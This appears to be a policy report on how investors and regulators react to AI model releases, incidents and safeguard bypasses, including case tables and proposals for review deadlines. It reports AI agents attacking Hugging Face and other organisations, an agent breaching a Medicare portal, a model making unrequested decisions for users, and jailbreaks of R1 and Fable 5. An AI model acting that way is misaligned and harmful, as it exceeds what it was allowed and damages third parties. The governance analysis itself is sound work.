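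Independent test results may also have arrived sooner. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked K3 third in the world on 17 July, the day after its release. That ranking could explain heavy selling on the 17th but not on the 16th. Taboga gives only a total for the two days, so daily figures for Zhipu and MiniMax would help test this explanation.

The two claims also differed in how easily outsiders could check them. Anyone with access to K3 could test its abilities and see its price within hours, but nobody could use R1 to confirm what DeepSeek had spent on training it. Investors had to decide whether to believe the company. The success of its app may have made them more willing to believe it, although an app's popularity is not evidence of what the model cost to train.

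Each of these explanations is probably partly right. The effect of experience matters most to a regulator, because an agency can assign people to watch for new models without first experiencing a shock itself.

### Averages over many releases

Larger samples avoid some of the problems of two hand-picked cases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers 29 releases by five leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by other companies, from March 2024 to March 2026.

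The study used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to build a weekly measure of growth in AI use. It then estimated each US company's exposure to AI use, meaning how strongly its shares had moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks. For each release, it compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth. If a release is good news for AI, the shares of the most exposed companies should do better.

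The table shows the lead of the high-exposure shares, with the release day as day 0. The adjusted figures allow for general influences on share prices, such as company size and recent performance.

| Releases | Days 0 to 1 | Days 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 by leading developers, unadjusted | 0.70% | 1.73% |
| 29 by leading developers, adjusted | 0.45% | 0.93% |
| 36 by others, unadjusted | 0.38% | 0.98% |
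| 36 by others, adjusted | 0.15% | 0.25% |

For the leading developers, 41% of the unadjusted lead and 48% of the adjusted lead had built up by the end of day 1, so more than half of the movement came on days 2 to 5. High-exposure shares also did better in weeks without a major release, by an average of 0.34%, so the lead would be larger over a longer window even without a release. Subtracting this background from the unadjusted figures leaves a lead of 0.57% after day 1 and 1.32% after day 5. Day 1 then accounts for 43% of the lead, close to the 41% before the subtraction.

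This pattern fits a delay of several days, but the evidence for it is weak. The adjusted lead for days 0 to 1 is not statistically significant, and the one for days 0 to 5 is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Borri and colleagues didn't test whether the lead differs between the two windows.

R1 may also have distorted the average. The study counts its release from 20 January, so the fall on 27 January lies outside the short window but inside the long one. If high-exposure shares had gained or lost 10% relative to the others that day, R1 alone would have moved the average by about 0.34 percentage points, a third of the difference between the two unadjusted windows.

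Some investors moved before the release. Starting the short window one day before the release raises the unadjusted lead from 0.70% to 1.13%. That day therefore added about 0.42 percentage points, slightly more than the daily average over the next two days. Rumours and leaks could explain this, since the first investors often hear of a model before its public release.

Bond prices move even more before release. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of open-weight models and 24 of closed ones. Relative to its trend, the yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Both changes began about seven business days before the release, grew until the release day and then levelled off.

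Björkegren reports results for every day up to 15 trading days after a release, partly because investors may need that long to understand it. He gives Nvidia's delayed fall as an example. But his bond results show little sign of such a delay. If investors had needed another week to understand the models, yields should have kept moving after the release.

These yields probably do not measure investors' understanding of the models. If investors were responding to a model's abilities, they should have reacted more strongly to better models, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference by performance or by distance from the best model available. He considers many explanations possible, including that companies happened to release open and closed models when the bond market was moving differently. His results are better evidence that investors care who can use a model than they are of how fast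 investors read a technical report.

### Old news on a front page

*Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) describes the classic example of a slow reaction to technical news. On a Sunday in May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about possible cancer drugs to which EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, had rights. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday, closed near $52, and were still above $30 three weeks later.

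The scientific journal *Nature* had published the finding more than five months earlier, and several newspapers had covered it in plain language at the time, including the *Times* itself on an inside page. Investors could already have understood the finding without reading the paper, so the prominence of the second story must explain much of the difference in how they reacted.

It's also unclear which price was right. Investors may have ignored valuable information for five months, overreacted to a headline, or both. A late reaction isn't necessarily better informed, as the Nvidia case also shows.

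Gong's study describes a possible modern parallel. In August 2025 and on 27 January 2026, Anthropic held online seminars on using its Claude Code tool for work that included updating old business software. This threatened the income of companies such as IBM and Accenture, which are paid to maintain and replace such software. Over the three days around the January seminar, the shares of eight such companies fell 2.2% relative to a group of other technology companies.

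The television network CNBC covered the subject on 23 February. From that day to 25 February, the eight companies fell a further 6.4% on the same measure. Gong puts the fall for 24 and 25 February alone at 0.9%, so about 5.5 points, or 86% of the three-day fall, came on the day of the coverage, nearly four weeks after the second seminar.

The comparison with EntreMed is imperfect because Gong doesn't separate the effect of the coverage from that of anything Anthropic may have published at about the same time. The sample is also tiny, and Gong calls the exercise exploratory. Still, the results suggest that investors had taken some notice in January and reacted much more strongly once the story was prominent.

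### What regulators can learn from investors

Regulators shouldn't assume that a disclosure is understood as soon as it is published. Investors with billions of dollars at stake took four trading days to react to DeepSeek's R1, even though the model was free to download and its price was public. The same delay would use up about a fifth of the business days in a 30-day review window. An agency without specialists could easily take longer, especially if the important figure is in a report on an earlier model, as DeepSeek's training cost figure was.

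The cases also suggest ways to shorten the delay. AI researchers were discussing R1 within days, so an agency that employs and consults a few of them has a good chance of noticing a similar release before newspapers cover it. An independent score published soon after release gives officials a comparison they can use without reading the whole system card. Since prominence seems to matter so much, regulators could also require developers to put their most worrying result on the first page.

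However, investors can act on much less evidence than a regulator can. A fund manager who suspects that a model is important can sell some shares within minutes, without anyone else's agreement, and buy them back the next day if the suspicion is wrong. An agency usually needs evidence that would survive a legal challenge, and several officials have to approve the decision. Even if officials understood a model as quickly as investors did, they would respond later. They should also be slower to trust a first impression, because the people who quickly sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were mostly wrong.

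More fundamentally, investors price profits, so a danger to the public affects a share price only if it will cost the company money. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 can be too proactive when instructions are unclear and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. A safety regulator would want to know much more about that, but the pattern of share price falls in July 2026 reflected commercial competition, and nothing in it suggests that investors were thinking about K3's behaviour. A dangerous skill can even make a company more valuable, since a model that is very good at finding security flaws also appeals to paying customers. Officials therefore can't conclude that a system card contains nothing alarming because share prices don't move after its release.

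Prices are also a poor guide to the companies most relevant to these reviews. Taboga had no ordinary share prices for OpenAI or Anthropic, so he used futures contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. Around K3's release, the OpenAI contracts fell 5.0% and the Anthropic contracts fell 1.8%. He warns that few people may trade these contracts and their prices may carry limited information.

There is almost no evidence on how fast markets react to incident disclosures, because all of these market studies concern new models or new capabilities. Huynh and colleagues did find that posts about xAI's Grok jumped during a scandal over child sexual abuse material, much as they had when Grok 4 came out. But they counted posts by week, so the figures can't show whether people reacted to the scandal within hours or days.

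Regulators could collect better evidence themselves at very little cost. For each model, an agency could record when it received each document, when a staff member first marked a finding as important, and when a senior official was told. After a dozen releases, it would know its own comprehension delay and would not have to estimate it from Nvidia's share price.

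## How fast regulators have acted on different kinds of information

An agency's response leaves far fewer dates to study than a share price does, but three are worth collecting in each case: when the event happened, when the authority learned of it, and when the authority took its first formal step, such as an order, an investigation or a request for information under a statute. Only the time between the second and third dates measures the agency's speed. The time between the first and second is a disclosure delay, which a faster agency couldn't have shortened.

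### Response times in eight cases

| What became known | Kind of disclosure | Event | Authority learned | First formal act | Days from event | Days from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China | Commercial, roughly | R1 released 20 January 2025 | By 28 January | Italian privacy authority's request for information, 28 January | 8 | At most 8 |
| R1 is easy to misuse | Technical | Same release | Anyone could test it from 20 January | CAISI's published evaluation, 30 September 2025 | 253 | At most 253 |
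| Grok produces sexualised images of real people | Incident | Late December 2025 | By 2 January 2026 | Indian government's notice to X, 2 January | About a week | A few at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at hacking | Technical | Announced 7 April 2026 | 7 April or earlier | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | 56 | At least 56 |
| Researchers bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Technical | Released 9 June 2026 | 11 June | US export-control letter, 12 June | 3 | 1 |
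| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Incident | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July at the earliest | EU information requests, 24 August | 44 | At most 35 |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | Incident | From April 2026 | By 30 July | EU information requests, 24 August | About four months | At least 25 |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | Incident | 18 June 2026 | 10 September | Not established | Unknown | Unknown |

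Two of these entries are formal acts only in a loose sense. CAISI's evaluation imposed no duty on anyone, and the executive order instructed agencies but only asked developers to volunteer.

### The same model after eight days and after 253

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest comparison because two authorities responded to the same release. On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's share price fell, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February at the privacy regulator's request.

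The Garante could act without testing the model because DeepSeek had disclosed in its own privacy policy that it sent the data to servers in China, and European data protection law already allowed urgent orders. The Garante also had experience with such cases, having temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. But its order dealt with an app and the data the app collected, so anyone in Italy could still download R1's weights and run the model on their own computer.

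CAISI tested the model itself and found, for example, that an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for bypassing safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. This finding is more relevant to safety than the location of a server, but CAISI needed test sets, computing power and comparison models to establish it.

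The 253 days are still far longer than such testing takes. Most of that time passed before the White House instructed CAISI, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The evaluation came out 69 days after that instruction.

Regulators acted quickly on Grok for much the same reasons as the Garante did in its case. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and the images appeared in public replies. On 2 January 2026, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to respond. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. On 12 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation, a week after first contacting X. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

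Officials could see the evidence on a public website, and sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, so nobody had to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. India still acted on the images 24 days before the Commission did. Both were responding to the same kind of disclosure, so the gap comes from differences in procedure and in how much evidence each authority wanted before it opened a case.

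### Incidents that officials heard about late

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report. Officials confirmed on 31 July that OpenAI had told the European Commission before it told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore learned of OpenAI's role no earlier than 20 July, 35 days before the first formal requests.

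The Commission had no power to send them for the first 13 of those days, because the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August. It then delayed for 22 days when it could have acted. On 31 July, one official was still saying that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

The requests almost certainly went out on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported by the 26th that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

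It's less clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the parallel rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. "First formal requests" is therefore a safer description than "first binding requests".

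The summer's incidents can't have been the only reason for them, either. One set concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. A second set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office. That set would probably have gone out even if no agent had attacked anyone.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews reporting that links the safety requests to the incidents. According to that reporting, the AI Office wrote to both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests that match the first set, so they are probably the same ones. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all, according to Constantin's *'AI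 must remain under human direction'* (2026).

Measuring the time to the first formal act also makes the AI Office look more passive than it was. The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice", so it makes a formal request only after some weeks of talks. These talks can achieve very little, though. In May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company and still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By then, the UK AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

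In the Medicare case, the breach took place on 18 June, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until 10 September, 84 days later. If Australia had opened an investigation the next day, a table that counted only from the event would have shown a response time of 85 days and made a very quick agency look slow. Similarly, Anthropic's intrusions began in April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July.

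The Hugging Face attack was different because the victim noticed it. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only nine days after it began, and Hugging Face had published its disclosure by then. When no victim raises an alarm, officials depend on the developer to find the incident in its own records and report it. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports starts at discovery, so even a rule like that would not have helped until the developer looked.

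### Whether visible harm brings faster action

In the fastest response in the table, the US government restricted Fable 5 one day after hearing about a technical finding, with no known victim. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim and was widely publicized, but the first European request still took up to five weeks. These cases run against the pattern suggested by Grok and CAISI's evaluation, in which officials respond to victims and neglect test results.

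Other things differ between the cases too. The entries in the middle three columns below are judgements.

| Case | Was there a legal power to use? | Political attention | Could officials check the evidence quickly? | Days from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's safeguards | Yes, but a disputed one | Very high | Partly, from a written report | 1 |
| Grok's images | Yes | High | Yes, on a public website | A few at most |
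| DeepSeek's data handling | Yes | High | Yes, from the privacy policy | At most 8 |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Not until 2 August | High | No, most records were OpenAI's | At most 35 |
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | None designed for it | High | Only by testing | At least 56 |
| R1's weaknesses | None | High in January, then lower | Only by testing | At most 253 |

In the three fastest cases, the authority had a power it was prepared to use and some evidence it could read without running an evaluation. These two conditions fit the differences in speed better than harm does. But six cases are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from political attention, because all three mostly occur together.

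Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are easier to compare because the developer, the government and the worry about hacking were the same. The government took at least 56 days to respond to Mythos Preview with an executive order, and one day to respond to Fable 5 with a letter to the company. An executive order has to go through several departments, while a letter to one company needs only a signature. The order was also delayed by 12 days when Trump called off the first signing. Officials were already working on the issue before the order was signed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) describes ten weeks of work with them on the approach behind the order, which puts the start at about 21 April, two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced.

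The government also responded to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI showed officials what the model could do and, at their request, gave it first to a small group of partners. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company warned against making such oversight "the long-term default". Nobody had been harmed or had reported a jailbreak. This case isn't in the table because a request isn't a formal act, but it's hard to explain without the political attention the Fable 5 order had created two weeks earlier.

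A larger problem is that a table of responses leaves out everything that got no response. Suppose agencies receive 20 incident reports and 20 technical warnings. They act on 12 of the incident reports, after an average of 20 days, and on two of the warnings, after an average of five. The table would show agencies acting four times as fast on technical warnings, but not that they did not act on 90% of the warnings and 40% of the incident reports.

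GPT-5.5 is one such omission. It has no row because the US government didn't restrict it, although it was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Some acts are also secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department doesn't publish letters like the one it sent to Anthropic. The public learned of that letter because Anthropic announced it. Tech Policy Press reports that, within days of the executive order, the administration also told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed.

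Researchers could run a fairer test by listing every serious incident report and every worrying evaluation result in, say, 2027, following each for 90 days, and comparing the share of each kind that led to a formal act. Until then, the cases support a more modest claim, that authorities act quickly when they already have a usable power and can check the evidence themselves. They can often check evidence of visible harm because victims complain and keep copies. A short, reproducible demonstration of a technical flaw can also give them evidence they can check.

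### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fastest response in the table is also the most disputed. Fable 5, the public version of the model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

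| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
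| 26 June | The Commerce Department exempts certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

People have counted the suspension as both 18 and 19 days, and both are right. The legal restriction lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but ordinary users went without Fable 5 for 19 days because access returned the day after the controls ended. The restriction on Mythos 5 lasted 14 days for the partners exempted on 26 June.

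### The legal basis for the order

Ten days after the executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, the letter used export-control law to impose a licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions the letter cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

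Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export if the underlying technology isn't transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

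The second provision fits the order especially badly because it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians on Anthropic's staff. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter never specified which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for widely distributed software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

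### The government's account and Anthropic's

The government and Anthropic agree on most of the dates but little else. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports that Sacks rejected Anthropic's claim that the flaw was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious more or less by definition. A senior official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* called the order "a last resort" after hours of begging.

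Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The letter contained no details of the concern. A source close to the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and nobody had objected.

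Even the origin of the warning is disputed. In the account of Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Jassy happened to be on a call with the White House about something else and mentioned the bypass. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a Politico report that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. If Politico is right, officials were already looking for problems with Fable 5. If they weren't, the fastest act in the table depended on a coincidence. (Other companies called too, at least five of them according to Axios, but only after the alarm had started.)

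The order may also have had another reason. Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reports that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would fit the cited law much better than Amazon's finding does, and it would explain why the order covered a model the finding didn't concern. However, Anthropic says officials didn't raise this suspicion when they discussed the bypass.

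Motives are hard to judge because the Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was suing it. Sacks denied any connection.

### A fast decision and a slow check

The case for acting before a full evaluation is reasonable. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and Anthropic itself had described models of this class as too dangerous to release without safeguards. The government could lift a suspension, as it did after 18 days, but nobody could reverse an attack on a hospital or a bank. If officials believed on 11 June that the bypass enabled Mythos-level hacking, waiting three weeks for the evaluation would have been irresponsible.

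But they could have checked that belief quickly. The obvious test was to give the same task to other public models, since a bypass adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic reported on the evening of 12 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon report described, so this comparison took about a day at most. By 30 June Anthropic had tested more models, and all of them, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

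These results come from a company with a stake in the outcome, and no independent tester has published a check of them. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with its contents. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, this undermines much of the case for the order, although generally strong safeguards can still have one serious hole.

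The government has published nothing comparable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also explained that, unlike an ordinary licence application, a letter of this kind doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). This is a large part of why the order took one day, and it meant that nobody outside a small group had to be convinced.

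The breadth of the order is its weakest point. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave those partners no new capabilities. Suspending Mythos 5 took a defensive tool away from the organisations most likely to be repairing vulnerabilities, and the department exempted some of them two weeks later.

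The 90-minute deadline also weakens Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem. A company can switch a model off in that time, but it can hardly train and test a new safeguard. Anthropic built one during the suspension. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests from programmers. If the bypass was as trivial as Anthropic maintains, users now face more false alarms for very little extra security. A critic could reply that Anthropic found time for the repair only after its model was suspended.

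On the public evidence, the order was fast but poorly founded, though officials may have had classified information that would change this assessment. They decided in one day and spent the next 18 days doing checks that would normally come first. A better-founded order could have been almost as quick. Officials could have spent a day running the same task on two or three other models, then suspended only Fable 5 and issued a letter stating the finding and what would end the restriction.

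The order had a lasting effect on the voluntary review scheme. When a committee member asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first. A developer now has to weigh offering its next model for up to 30 days of review against the risk of a letter three days after launch.

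## Deciding what happens when the time runs out and after release

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model but doesn't say what happens after that. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer can presumably release the model once the 30 days are over, whatever the reviewers have found. The order's text in the Federal Register provides no appeal and creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer couldn't use it to hold officials to the deadline. After the suspension of Fable 5, few developers would want to release a model at the end of the 30 days without asking the government first.

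### Who pays for a slow reviewer

Suppose Heron's reviewers have 30 days and need 40. If the release goes ahead when the 30 days end, the public uses the model for ten days before the reviewers know whether it is dangerous. If the release waits, the developer loses ten days of sales and its customers lose ten days of use.

The default also affects how people behave during the review. When the release will proceed even if the review is unfinished, officials have a strong reason to finish on time, since they will have to explain themselves if the model does harm. But the developer has a reason to answer questions slowly, because it can release the model on day 30 with some of them unanswered.

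If a release must still wait when the review time runs out, the agency has less reason to hurry than the developer does. Officials usually get more blame for allowing a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one. A shortage of evaluators would also prolong the wait for the developer and its customers. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" before the government began deciding on releases, according to PYMNTS.

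Each default therefore needs a safeguard. If the agency's silence counts as approval, the agency needs the power to stop a dangerous release before the deadline. Someone outside the agency must be able to force a decision if silence counts as refusal. American drug and merger law have dealt with both problems for decades.

### Thirty days for a drug trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under FDA regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, or earlier if the agency agrees, unless it imposes a "clinical hold".

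Under the regulations, the grounds for a hold on a first trial include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. The last ground would be very useful in an AI review. A company can't get past the review by withholding information until the 30 days are over, because the missing information is itself a reason to stop the trial.

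The FDA normally tries to settle a problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone but must give written reasons within 30 days. The company can ask it to reconsider. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has another 30 days to reply, but the trial can't go ahead until the agency agrees, even if that deadline passes without a reply. A trial can go ahead without a reply only if the FDA hasn't identified a specific problem.

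Drug law supports letting a limited release to partners proceed when the review time runs out, but it doesn't support doing the same for a general release. A limited release is the closest equivalent of a first drug trial, which typically involves 20 to 80 people who have consented and whom doctors monitor closely. Selling the drug to the public requires the FDA's explicit approval, however long that takes. Even comparing a partner release to a trial favors AI developers, because people in a drug trial mostly risk their own health, while a partner's AI agent can attack somebody else's computers.

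### Thirty days for a merger

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer). If neither agency acts in that time, the companies can complete the merger.

Before the 30 days end, the agency handling the case can ask for more information. This "second request" extends the waiting period until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. Suppose the agency sends the request on day 30 and the companies take 90 days to answer it. The waiting period then lasts

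$$30 + 90 + 30 = 150 \text{ days}$$

The agency can normally do this only once, and does so for only a few percent of notified mergers. Most companies get a quick answer, and the agencies spend their time on the difficult cases.

If the agency still objects on day 150, it has to ask a court to block the merger, which can otherwise go ahead. The law expressly lets the agencies challenge a merger even after the waiting period has expired.

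A similar system for AI would let most models through after 30 days and require a judge's order to stop the rest. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but they would need a statute that specifies when a model is too dangerous to release, and Congress hasn't passed one.

### When the clock may stop

A rigid deadline would reward a developer whose test server fails for two weeks, so regulators need some way to pause or extend the review window, although either power could be abused.

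| Reason for more time | How someone could abuse it | A reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hasn't supplied information or access it owes | The agency keeps finding new gaps | One list of missing items, early in the window; the clock restarts on delivery |
| The developer changes the model | The agency treats every small fix as a new model, or the developer calls a large change a fix | Extra days only for repeating the tests that the change affects |
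| Reviewers make an alarming discovery | The agency cites a vague worry on the last day | One extension of fixed length, for a named test |
| Both sides agree to wait | The developer agrees because it fears retaliation | A maximum total length that no agreement can exceed |

Merger law has had trouble with most of these. A second request can demand an enormous number of documents, so the law requires each agency to have a senior official outside the case hear complaints that a request is too burdensome. An agency can make only one such request, but it can get more time by agreement. Companies often promise to wait some weeks after complying before they complete a merger, because otherwise the agency would sue immediately. A buyer can also withdraw its notification and refile within two business days, which gives the agency another 30 days without a second fee. These arrangements often suit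 both sides, but they make the statutory 30 days a poor guide to how long a contested merger takes.

The last row of the table matters most for an AI review. A developer that depends on the government for contracts, export permissions and goodwill can hardly refuse a request for two more weeks. A 30-day window with one possible 15-day extension should therefore end by day 45, even if the developer agrees to more time. Days when the clock stopped because the developer hadn't delivered something don't count toward the 45.

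### The GPT-5.6 rollout

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of what happens without such rules. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said in early June it would comply with the new executive order. OpenAI then planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June.

The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to start with government-approved partners instead. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives some support for this, describing Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. Sol also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox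 browsers and the building blocks of an attack on them, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 12 June | OpenAI and the administration are already discussing the release |
| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and tells staff about the limited preview |
| 26 June | The preview begins |
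| 7 July | OpenAI announces the public release date and extends the preview worldwide |
| 9 July | Public release |

The preview started with 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quartz (2026). Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Altman told staff in a memo that officials were "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI's public announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) relays a third account, from the company, in which it supplied names and the government gave feedback. These accounts are compatible if the feedback could include a refusal. Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted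 in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

During this time, OpenAI had human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks and checked whether the safeguards were blocking legitimate work. CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions immediately, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Sending experts was a sensible way to shorten the comprehension delay, and other developers should do the same.

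On 7 July, Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved the wide release of GPT-5.6. Axios cited one unnamed source, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*.

The preview lasted 13 days, and Engadget points out that the whole process took less than the order's 30 days. But those 30 days end when partners receive a model, so the order's text doesn't mention the preview period, which was the most visible wait in the scheme's first months.

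It is also unclear when the review started. It lasted 13 days if it began with the preview, and 15 if it began with Altman's conversation with Lutnick. If officials had access to the model during the talks that began before 12 June, the review took at least 27 days and may have exceeded 30.

The grounds for an extension were equally unclear. Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks" after the preview, and he got it. But according to Axios, Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model before release, and there was no public list of those parts. If one of them had wanted another month, OpenAI could not have cited a rule against it.

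The review also ended without a published decision, finding or set of conditions. Tom's Hardware reports a source's claim that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If that is right, release depended on approval in practice, although the scheme's text implies that release can go ahead once the review window expires.

### Proposals to reform the federal scheme

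Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, uses the GPT-5.6 case in Tech Policy Press to argue for a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. If officials want to keep restricting it, they would have to invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Every review would end in one of five outcomes:

- the release proceeds
- it proceeds with conditions
- the developer deploys the model only to a limited group
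- it delays the release for a fixed time while reviewers gather more evidence
- the government restricts the model under a named legal authority

Officials would give written reasons for the outcome, based on published standards. A developer that disagreed could appeal to a different government authority, and any restriction would state how it could be lifted.

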